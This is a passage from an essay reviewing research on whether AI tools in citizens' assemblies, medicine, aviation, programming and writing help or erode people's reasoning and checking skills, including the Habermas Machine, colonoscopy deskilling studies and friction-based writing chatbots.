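It isn't always obvious how to classify a tool. Chwalisz and colleagues count AI that filters and prioritises members' questions for experts as support, although deciding which question matters most is part of reasoning. Tools for self-reflection can also steer people. Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop one for assemblies in Japan, warns of "ventriloquism with good UX", in which the software composes a coherent opinion and presents it to the member as if they had expressed it.

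A professional human facilitator who runs every discussion may also leave the members no better at running one themselves, so Chwalisz and colleagues want facilitators to step back as a group improves. Because human facilitators can have this effect too, the case against automated ones is slightly weaker. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes a 2023 study in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. Those participants probably learned little about facilitating, but most members of an ordinary assembly don't facilitate either.

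Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested few of these tools by taking them away, so the table is mostly informed guesswork. Their evidence that AI weakens reasoning comes partly from the MIT essay study, Gerlich's research and Liu's experiments, none of which shows a lasting loss of skill. They call for long-term studies of how different kinds of assembly affect each skill.

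### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Chwalisz and colleagues are particularly critical of AI that writes a consensus for people who have not talked to one another. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which a team led by Google DeepMind named after the philosopher. Tessler and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

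1. Each participant privately wrote an opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the system treated these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election.
3. Participants saw several of the drafts and ranked them themselves. The winner went back to the group.
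4. Each participant privately wrote a critique of the winning statement.
5. The system used the critiques to draft revised statements. Participants ranked these too, then chose between the best original and the best revision.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups act as a mediator and write group statements too. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly than the mediators' after an adjustment for length.

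The critiques seem to have improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, they also preferred revisions based on their critiques to statements from a version of the machine that hadn't been given the critiques, so the preference wasn't just a result of the extra effort.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by six to nine points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person changing sides in every five groups. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement.

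The machine's revised statements reflected minority as well as majority opinions. On average, 29% of a group held the minority position, and the revised statements gave their opinions a weight of about 36%, according to software that placed each text on a scale between the two positions.

Tessler and colleagues then recruited 200 people representative of the UK population for three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert testimony or fact-finding, and the participants never spoke to one another.

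### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

Suppose a resident writes that closing the street would stop deliveries, a cyclist writes that the street is dangerous, and the AI proposes a closure that begins after the morning deliveries. Both may be happy with that, but neither had to think of it or explain to the other why their concern mattered. Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that such a process counts as deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post that accepts the study's statistics, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

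Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes the objection more precise by arguing that people's rankings show they find a statement acceptable, but not whether they took in one another's reasons or the model found wording that offended nobody. Flechtner doesn't say the results are wrong, but suggests using the Deliberative Reason Index to tell the two explanations apart.

The index measures whether people who see an issue similarly also want similar policies. Members of a group rate a list of considerations, such as "shops depend on passing trade", and rank the possible policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings. The group's score is the average across all pairs of:

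1 − 2 × the gap between the two correlations

If two residents' ratings correlate at 0.7 but their rankings at only 0.2, the gap is 0.5 and the pair scores 0. If their rankings correlate at 0.6 after a discussion, the gap falls to 0.1 and their score rises to 0.8. People can score highly even if they disagree about everything, as long as their reasons and preferences differ to the same degree. In 12 real assemblies with 407 members, the average score rose by about 0.1.

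Applying the index to the Habermas Machine would be a good but incomplete test. Residents who all believed the same false traffic figures could still be perfectly consistent. The index also measures the group only at the end of the process, so it can't show whether the members could reason as well about the next issue.

In defense of AI mediation, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* argues that people may be more candid when nobody in the group can judge them, and notes that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints. It leaves open whether trust and empathy are needed for a good proposal, or for people to accept it in the long run. It also points out that a public decision affects far more people than can fit in a room. If AI lets thousands contribute, their gain may outweigh what a few dozen members lose by not meeting.

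The last reply is the strongest, but it is about who gets heard and doesn't show that anyone gets better at reasoning. Participants did get some practice by writing their own opinion before seeing any AI text, as Fourie advises, and by having to find fault with the AI's draft, which is useful practice for human oversight. But they didn't have to answer anyone who disagreed with them.

Checking the draft also gets harder as groups grow. In a group of five, each person can see whether the statement includes their point. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* suggests including 1,000 residents by splitting them into 100 groups of ten, merging the groups' statements ten at a time, then merging the ten results. Residents could inspect the statement at each stage, but it would be hard for anyone to tell whether a sentence in the final text reflected what people had written or the model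 had invented it.

### AI as preparation for a discussion

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which AI asked people questions before they talked to one another without it. The 1,173 American participants read a short briefing on one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, a third of them talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Another third wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three who had done the same task.

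An AI model scored each relevant message for qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored higher than those who had watched the video (d = 0.31) or written alone (d = 0.27). The benefit was concentrated in groups with people on both sides, and the three conditions scored about equally in groups that started without opposing members.

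Writing alone did not measurably improve the discussion. It also left people slightly more extreme in their positions than the video did, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict, and less confident that they understood the policy. This is further evidence against the idea that writing by itself prepares people to reason with others, although seven minutes is a short time.

None of the seven separate qualities clearly improved compared with the video group, though justification, respect for counterarguments and efforts to reach consensus trended upward. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot said they understood opponents' reasons better than the others did, but this advantage faded once everyone had talked. Opinions changed by about the same amount overall in all three conditions, but the chatbot group changed their minds earlier, while reflecting, and the video group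 did so more during the discussion. Perhaps the chatbot gave people a head start on thinking that a conversation would have made them do anyway.

The chatbot and the scorer both used Google's Gemma 4, so the scorer might favour the kind of reasoning the chatbot encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found them reliable. A more serious limitation is that people discussed the policy they had just been thinking about. The experiment therefore shows that AI can prepare people for one discussion, but they might need the chatbot again before the next.

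### Arguing with an AI opponent

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 469 Americans argued about political issues with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Some argued for their own view and others against it, and the chatbot always took the opposite side. Another 58 people wrote essays without AI. Two weeks later, participants could repeat the task on a new issue.

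People who argued for their own view initially moved further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view (d = 0.20), and the gap between how they rated people on each side shrank more (d = 0.21). The chatbot had given them good arguments for the opposing view, while people who argued against their own view heard a fluent defence of what they already believed. Straight afterwards, this second group reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than people who had made the same kind of argument in an essay (d = 0.53).

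Over the next two weeks, however, the people who had argued against their own view became slightly more likely to say that they generally try to see things from other people's perspectives, while those who had argued for their own view did not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people kept thinking about the arguments they had worked out themselves but gradually forgot the chatbot's rebuttals. This resembles the "sleeper effect" in persuasion research, in which a message gains influence once people forget their reason for discounting it.

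The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a delayed gain is weak. The researchers had not planned this analysis, about a third of participants did not return, and the comparison with essay writers rested on only ten people. By the end of the second session, neither group had clearly gained in perspective-taking since the start of the study. The gap in how participants rated the two sides had narrowed at first, but it had widened again when they returned, although they were now rating people on a different issue.

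The delayed measure was also an empathy questionnaire, so it can't show whether participants argued better. For people arguing against their own view, a collaborative chatbot worked better than an adversarial one, so designers of practice tools may not want the chatbot to try to win the argument.

### Agora and the skill of finding consensus

Agora, a tool from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oxford, is meant to teach people to write proposals that others can support (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). An AI first interviewed 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should prefer domestic job applicants. A user drafts a policy on one of these topics, and a language model predicts how much each interviewee would support it. The user can click on an interviewee to hear clips of them explaining their views, then revise the policy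 and see how the predictions change.

The researchers tested Agora on 44 university students. Some used the full version, while the rest saw only how predicted support was distributed, not anyone's reasons. Students who used the full version scored higher on understanding other people's perspectives (d = 0.82), the only one of five survey scales to show a statistically significant difference. Their proposals also acknowledged opposing views more often, as scored by an AI model (an average of 0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for the other group), but were not clearly more specific or better justified.

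Both groups ended with predicted support of roughly 70% to 75%. A student who could not hear the interviewees described adding words that "mask the meaning" of the proposal. This supports Flechtner's point about the Habermas Machine, since people can get a text that scores well for agreement without dealing with the reasons for disagreement. The model's predictions matched the interviewees' stated votes on the original policies 82% of the time, but that doesn't show it correctly predicted their reactions to the students' revisions.

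Ravi and colleagues measured what students wrote with Agora and how they felt afterwards, so the results don't show whether students would write better proposals without it. Of the experiments in this section, only Li's tested how people reasoned with others after the AI was removed, and it did so within minutes. Zhu's participants answered questions about themselves two weeks later, before talking to the chatbot again. Tessler and colleagues measured people's positions after the sessions, not their ability to argue for them.

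### Deliberation at scale

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI could bring deliberation to far more people by prompting them to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions, and moderating discussions, all at low cost. They want people to keep making the judgements, and they warn against over-reliance on AI. To prevent it, they propose making AI assistance optional, offering several suggestions instead of one, having people check what AI writes, and deliberately leaving some effort in the process. They admit that the evidence shows only that parts of this can work in carefully designed settings.

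They also distinguish between AI that finds agreement in what people have already written and AI that writes a consensus for them, and they say the second kind risks replacing deliberation. By that standard the Habermas Machine is risky, although they also cite it as an example of AI identifying emerging consensus. The distinction is hard to apply because any summary of a thousand letters needs wording that none of the writers chose.

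Flechtner's experiments give reason not to go further and let models deliberate in citizens' place. In a study of 1,980 runs, groups of five AI agents discussed 12 topics from real assemblies. Their discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 for qualities such as respect and justification, almost as high as the 2.98 for human discussions. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' reasoning index rose by only about 0.03, less than a third of the human gain. The agents also began with about a third of the diversity of human groups and rarely defended incompatible positions. Giving them the values of real assembly members made them more diverse but did not improve the index.

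The experiments used models from late 2025, so newer ones may do better, and they did not test whether using AI weakens citizens' reasoning. They do show that a discussion can score well on how people talk without much change in how they reason together. Li's study relied on a similar measure of discussion quality, so its gains might partly reflect better manners and fuller sentences. Adding the reasoning index to that experiment would help settle this.

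If 50 members of an assembly each spent 40 hours on the street closure, they would get 2,000 hours of practice in total, the same as 8,000 residents who each spent 15 minutes in an online consultation run by AI. The consultation would include far more of the town, but the assembly would probably teach more if skill at argument takes sustained practice, as it seemed to for Kuhn and Crowell's pupils. A chatbot that asks good questions could make those 15 minutes more useful, particularly if the residents then had to discuss their answers with one another.

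## Skill loss among people who check AI's work: endoscopists, pilots and programmers

If a council runs a consultation with AI, someone has to check that the final summary matches what residents wrote. Doctors, pilots and programmers already do similar checking, and researchers have tested whether they keep their skill at work that a machine now does for them. Some of these professionals had used automation for months or years, so the results are relevant to the third link, lasting loss of skill. They are also relevant to the part of the fourth link that concerns human oversight.

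### Taking over when the machine fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable. They then leave the operators whatever they could not automate, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over if it fails. To take over, an operator needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Both come from running the process by hand, which the operator no longer does. Bainbridge wrote that a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one".

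Inner Airmanship (2018), a website about flying, quotes Bainbridge's point that when an operator has to step in, something is probably wrong with the process, so routine actions won't be enough. The operator therefore needs more skill than usual, despite having had less practice.

Bainbridge thought the problem might stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand and could draw on that experience. Those operators risk losing their skills (deskilling), while successors who never ran the plant by hand risk not acquiring them at all (never-skilling).

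Airline pilots are a good test because autopilots have done much of their flying for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

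Pilots can also lose hand-flying skill. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach manually in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. The study didn't follow the same pilots from before they used automation, so other differences between pilots or tasks could explain some of the results.

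Casner's results are more worrying for public reasoning, which consists almost entirely of thinking. Airlines can also send pilots back to the simulator every few months, whereas nobody tests whether the secretary of a residents' association can still find a flaw in a traffic report.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The main comparison included only colonoscopies done without AI, in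 roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and it remained after adjustments for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspects that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame, according to Fortune (2025).

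But nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI, so something else may have changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with or without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, as we would expect if those early rates had been partly luck.

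Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopy patients, no better than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors working without AI may have lost skill by using it at other times. But a change in the patients would explain the low figure just as well, since it would reduce detection both with and without AI.

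Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 millimetres across, whether or not it was an adenoma.

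| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was measurably better or worse after AI than before. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, which almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors. The three with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and this raised the group's average.

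Both studies may be right. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen's had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their ability to recognise adenomas but become less vigilant because they were used to a machine pointing them out. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

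The Norwegian trial included so few experienced doctors that it can't rule out a fall of about five percentage points in their detection rate. It also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two years they took part, which could have hidden a loss of skill. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unassisted detection did not decline, and the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal". On balance, AI may make experienced doctors less attentive when it is off, but there is little evidence that it permanently weakens their skill.

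### Finding faults in AI-written code

Programmers are more like people who delegate a letter, because AI writes something they then have to understand and answer for. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and a randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

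The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the two researchers did the work. The effect size was 0.74, between medium and large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors, and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. Both groups had read plenty of code, but people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. Debugging, the skill that suffered most, is one that people need to check AI's code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break down the results this way, so the finding needs to be replicated.

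They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
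| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who used AI to understand the code did about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the approach caused the scores. The people who kept asking AI to fix their code scored lowest and took longest. They hadn't avoided work, and some may have been struggling from the start.

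The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people failed to learn in half an hour. As with Liu's fraction problems, they might have caught up later. They were also told to work as fast as they could, which encourages copying. But many people use AI even without encouragement. In two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

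How well people can check code also depends on how well they know the particular program. In an experiment described in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 35 students, academics and software developers wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both, and in a third, unfamiliar piece. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they wrote alone, 80% in the code they wrote with the chatbot and 67% in the unfamiliar code.

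The chatbot saved people about ten minutes of programming and added only 30 seconds when they looked for errors, so it saved time overall on these small tasks. But people missed 20% of the errors in the chatbot's code, compared with 11.5% in their own. Those who reused more of its code and copied more of the task description into their requests also took longer to find each error. All the code had passed the researchers' tests before they planted the errors, so passing them didn't show that people understood their code. One participant recalled thinking that the work was done once the tests passed, and that the rest was "a problem for my future self."

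An AI that makes fewer errors can make up for weaker checking, as long as those errors are no harder to find. Suppose a programmer and an AI each make 50 errors. At the rates in this experiment, the programmer would miss about 6 of their own errors and 10 of the AI's. If the AI made only 25 errors, the programmer would miss 5, slightly fewer than in their own code.

The experiment used a small model and a chat window, which left people a lot to do. Coding agents leave much less, because they build whole programs with little help. *The Comprehension Gap* cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website, and those who used an agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. The paper also cites a study of 21 people that found no major difference in understanding between working with AI and working without it, so the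 size of the effect is still very uncertain.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* reports a survey of 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, 99% of whom said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most programmers have probably accepted faulty code from a colleague too, so a more telling result is that 93% agreed AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. Developers who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. Having written the code predicted how well people understood it, but seniority did not.

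### Learning a job that AI already does

A senior developer who checks AI's code badly can still draw on years of writing code. Someone who starts their career with AI may never gain that experience, as Bainbridge foresaw for the second generation of operators.

Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, searching and trial and error. One said it sometimes felt as if "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". In 12 of the 13 accounts, junior developers now asked AI instead of senior colleagues how to implement something. They still asked seniors about a project's conventions, business rules and overall design.

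This could be a sensible division of labour, since it saves senior colleagues' time for questions that need their judgement. But juniors may find it hard to develop judgement about a program's design if they have never struggled to build one. The interviews can't show whether this is happening, because nobody knows how good these developers would have become without AI.

A proper test would compare people who trained for years with and without AI. The Norwegian trial comes closest of the studies here, and its less experienced doctors showed no sign of harm. But they had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial started, so they had learned the basics without AI, unlike a pupil who has used a chatbot since their first essay.

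AI also lets people do things they could never have done alone. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described work that had been beyond their reach. Like the tenant who would never have complained to the housing office, these developers lose no practice by having AI do that work. But it is also the work they are least able to check. Choudhuri similarly describes AI as able to supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to people.

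Public reasoning could follow the pattern Bainbridge described. Most adults who now judge letters written by chatbots learned to argue before chatbots existed, and they may judge them quite well. We can't infer from studies of these adults how well today's 14-year-olds will judge such letters at 40.

### What human oversight requires

Outside programming, too, work seems to be shifting from doing tasks to checking how AI does them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, about 936 times they had used generative AI. The workers said they put their effort into verifying information, adapting AI's answers to their needs and supervising the task. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported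 more.

These are self-reports and correlations, so they don't show that trust makes people careless. It may also be reasonable to think less critically about a task that AI reliably gets right, though people risk misjudging when they can relax. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested 85 people with four versions of an AI assistant. Those with a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. The programmers in the comprehension experiment judged themselves more accurately, since those who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster.

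Knowing how an AI works may not make people better at checking it. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant whose suggestions sometimes contained planted spelling or grammar mistakes. Some participants had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the rest had also learned how it worked. Those who had learned how it worked left more grammatical errors in their letters, perhaps because they trusted the assistant more. The study was small, and its eight-person pilot had pointed the other way. But a false claim about deliveries may be harder to notice than bad grammar.

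*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors in that trial would have done better to accept the AI's answers, so it is hard to defend human oversight on the grounds that people are more accurate on average. Stronger reasons for oversight are that it can catch the occasional serious failure and that it keeps somebody answerable for the decision. Both require people who can tell when the AI is wrong, and Sánchez also describes a trial in which wrong advice from AI misled even doctors who had been trained to use it.

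One reply is that machines can do much of the checking. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so mathematicians don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or look for its mistakes. AI now writes formal proofs of research-level theorems, and programmers can use the same approach to prove that software meets a precise specification of what it must do. In these fields, it would matter much less if people became worse at finding errors.

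People still have to decide whether the theorem or specification matches what they meant. A proof can guarantee that a payment system never charges a customer twice, but not that the charge is fair. Most of the work in answering public questions is making judgments of this kind. Software could confirm that the figures in the council's traffic report add up, but it couldn't prove that fewer accidents justify a longer walk for the neighbour who has difficulty walking, because residents disagree about how much each should count and no specification can settle that disagreement.

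If an AI system recommends closing a street, residents and councillors have to use public reasoning to check the recommendation, as they would a neighbour's, by asking what it leaves out and whether the people who would lose by it have a good objection. The programming experiments suggest that people get worse at finding faults when AI does the work that would have taught them to recognise those faults. The same may be true of arguments, but that is still a guess, because the studies tested people on code, polyps and grammar.

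## Writing tools designed to keep people practising

If people lose practice because AI does the whole task, one remedy is a tool that does less of it. Designers have tried making people write first, limiting use of the AI, slowing it down, having it ask questions, mapping arguments on screen and showing users how much they rely on it. Most of these tools change how people write while they are using them. Few of the experiments later tested how well people did without AI, and the main one that did used fraction problems rather than writing tasks.

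### A letter about a bus route

Suppose a council plans to save money by ending a bus service at 7 pm, and a hospital cleaner who finishes work at 10 pm wants to object. The cleaner asks an ordinary chatbot for a letter against the cut. It writes four tidy paragraphs about isolated older people, carbon emissions, the night-time economy and personal safety, and the cleaner adds the bus number and sends the letter.

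A tool could instead ask questions and leave the writing to the cleaner. When it asks why the cut matters, the cleaner writes that the walk home takes an hour. When it asks who else would be affected, the cleaner names everyone on the late shift, which is a reason that a councillor who drives to work can assess. The tool then asks for the strongest argument for the cut. The cleaner takes longer to answer this, but eventually writes that the evening buses are often nearly empty and the savings would keep daytime buses running. That is true of the 8 pm and 9 pm buses, but the 10.15 is usually full, so the cleaner gives up on saving every evening bus and writes a letter asking the council to keep the 10.15.

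| Skill | With the tool that drafts | With the tool that asks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding reasons | The AI supplies them | The cleaner finds them, including one that matters to other people |
| Foreseeing objections | The cleaner can skip this | The cleaner works out the case for the cut |
| Judging evidence | The cleaner could check the AI's claims, but may not | The cleaner compares "the buses are empty" with what they have seen |
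| Stating a position | One line to the chatbot | A whole letter |
| Revising it | Only if the draft seems wrong | The cleaner drops most of the original demand |

The cleaner's own letter is also more useful to the council, which may not know that the 10.15 is full. But writing it might take half an hour instead of two minutes, and a tired person may give up and send nothing. Small differences between tools matter too, because a tool that states the strongest objection itself lets the cleaner practise answering it but not foreseeing it. The example also assumes that the cleaner cooperates, which people in the studies below didn't always do.

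### Writing first, or getting less help

The simplest way to keep people practising is to limit how much they can use AI. In the pilot study *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) asked 24 students to write a short essay on whether students should choose subjects that interest them or ones that lead to jobs. Eight students had no AI, and eight could use a chatbot as much as they liked. The other eight could send the chatbot at most three messages, and it replied with general guidance in no more than 100 words.

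All three groups got almost the same average mark, between 88% and 90%. The clearest difference was in how the students regarded their essays. Five of the eight with limited access said they would hand theirs in as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. Christenson and colleagues suggest that limiting AI may be a better policy than banning it. But a gap of three students would arise by chance about 30% of the time, and nobody tested whether students who felt an essay was theirs could write the next one.

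The students with limited access also used more of their messages for major revisions, while those with unlimited access asked for more small corrections. The researchers see the limited group's use as more strategic. However, they count asking the chatbot to rewrite the entire essay as a major revision, and that gives a student little writing practice. The limited chatbot also differed in the number, length and content of its replies, so the study can't show which of these limits mattered.

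Six of the eight students with unlimited access still started writing by themselves. They were paid volunteers in a supervised session, so this is weak evidence of what students do at home close to a deadline.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a chatbot could anchor people to particular information and positions. People who started on their own could think more critically, but only if they had enough time for the task. Chen and Gero's own experiment suggests that a first attempt isn't enough if the chatbot can then finish the task.

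### Obstacles in the chat

Chen and Gero built six chatbots, each with a deliberate obstacle (designers call this "friction"). They had 24 people each write eight answers of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power: one with each of the six chatbots, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. People rated how strongly they felt that the writing was theirs, and the average with the ordinary chatbot was 2 out of 5. The table shows the increases over that average.

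| Version | How it works | Rise in ownership (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | The chatbot never answers, only asks | 2.25 |
| Long requests | A request needs at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long as the request | 1.92 |
| One sentence | Each reply is a single sentence | 1.38 |
| Timer | The reply disappears after 15 seconds, and copying is impossible | 1.21 |
| Own answer first | The user writes a tentative answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
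| Four keys | The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 |
| No AI | The user writes alone | 2.71 |

After an interview and some arithmetic, participants tried to recall what they had written. They scored 0.38 out of 1 for text written with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 for text written with the questions-only version and 0.88 for text written alone. Writing an answer first was the only obstacle that did not measurably improve recall. It led people to bring their own ideas to the conversation earlier, but the chatbot could then turn those ideas into finished prose for them to adopt, so they might still leave the rest of the argument to it.

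Writing took longer with all six versions than with the ordinary chatbot and, on average, longer than with no AI. Writing without AI also produced the best recall and the strongest sense of ownership. So for a short text that somebody can manage unaided, writing without the chatbot seems to be the best way to practise. Obstacles make more sense for people who need some help, or who would otherwise let the chatbot do all the writing.

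Participants put some of their extra effort into dealing with the obstacles instead of writing. One person padded requests with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies back in. A third complained that supplying 100 words to get 50 was "not a good trade-off". With the timer, some people focused on coping with the disappearing text. Many participants wanted to be able to turn the obstacles on and off.

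The session lasted about an hour, and Chen and Gero did not test whether people later wrote better without AI or would have kept using any of the six. They suggest studying, over days or weeks, when and why people turn such obstacles on, which would be much more informative than another one-hour comparison.

### Questions before suggestions

A chatbot that only asks questions can be maddening for someone who already knows what they want to say. One of Chen and Gero's participants had settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, but the chatbot asked more questions. The cleaner could have the same trouble, because answering questions won't supply the council's passenger figures.

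Prober.ai, a prototype for students writing argumentative essays, gives some help but makes the student work for it. Bi, Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Prober.ai*, describe how it works:

1. The student writes an essay without help and submits it.
2. The student chooses one of two critics. "Reviewer #2" asks four questions, about the main claim, the reasoning behind it, the opposing view and how far the argument extends. "Confused Reader" asks for one clarification and invites the student to think of other explanations.
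3. The student writes a defence in reply to a question.
4. If the defence is good enough, the tool unlocks a suggestion of under 130 words for improving the essay. It may not write a replacement paragraph.

Reviewer #2 might ask the cleaner which buses the council should keep, why an hour's walk justifies the cost, what a daytime passenger would say, and whether the same argument would save every quiet route in the county. These questions cover most of what a good opponent would raise.

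The difficult part is deciding when a defence is good enough. In an earlier version, typing a single character unlocked the suggestion. Now a simple program checks for at least 18 words, a reasoning word such as "because", and some overlap with the question. If any of these is missing, the student gets advice on improving the defence. After two failed attempts, an honest effort of ten words is enough. A defence that passes goes to a language model, GPT-5.6, which can still send it back.

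Bi and colleagues claim that this "provably" puts effort before help, which is too strong. A circular answer such as "The evening bus matters because the evening bus is important to people who need the evening bus at night" would probably pass the simple program. GPT-5.6 might catch it, but a student can ask another chatbot for a defence that GPT-5.6 would accept. The tool can prove only that a person or a chatbot produced a plausible answer.

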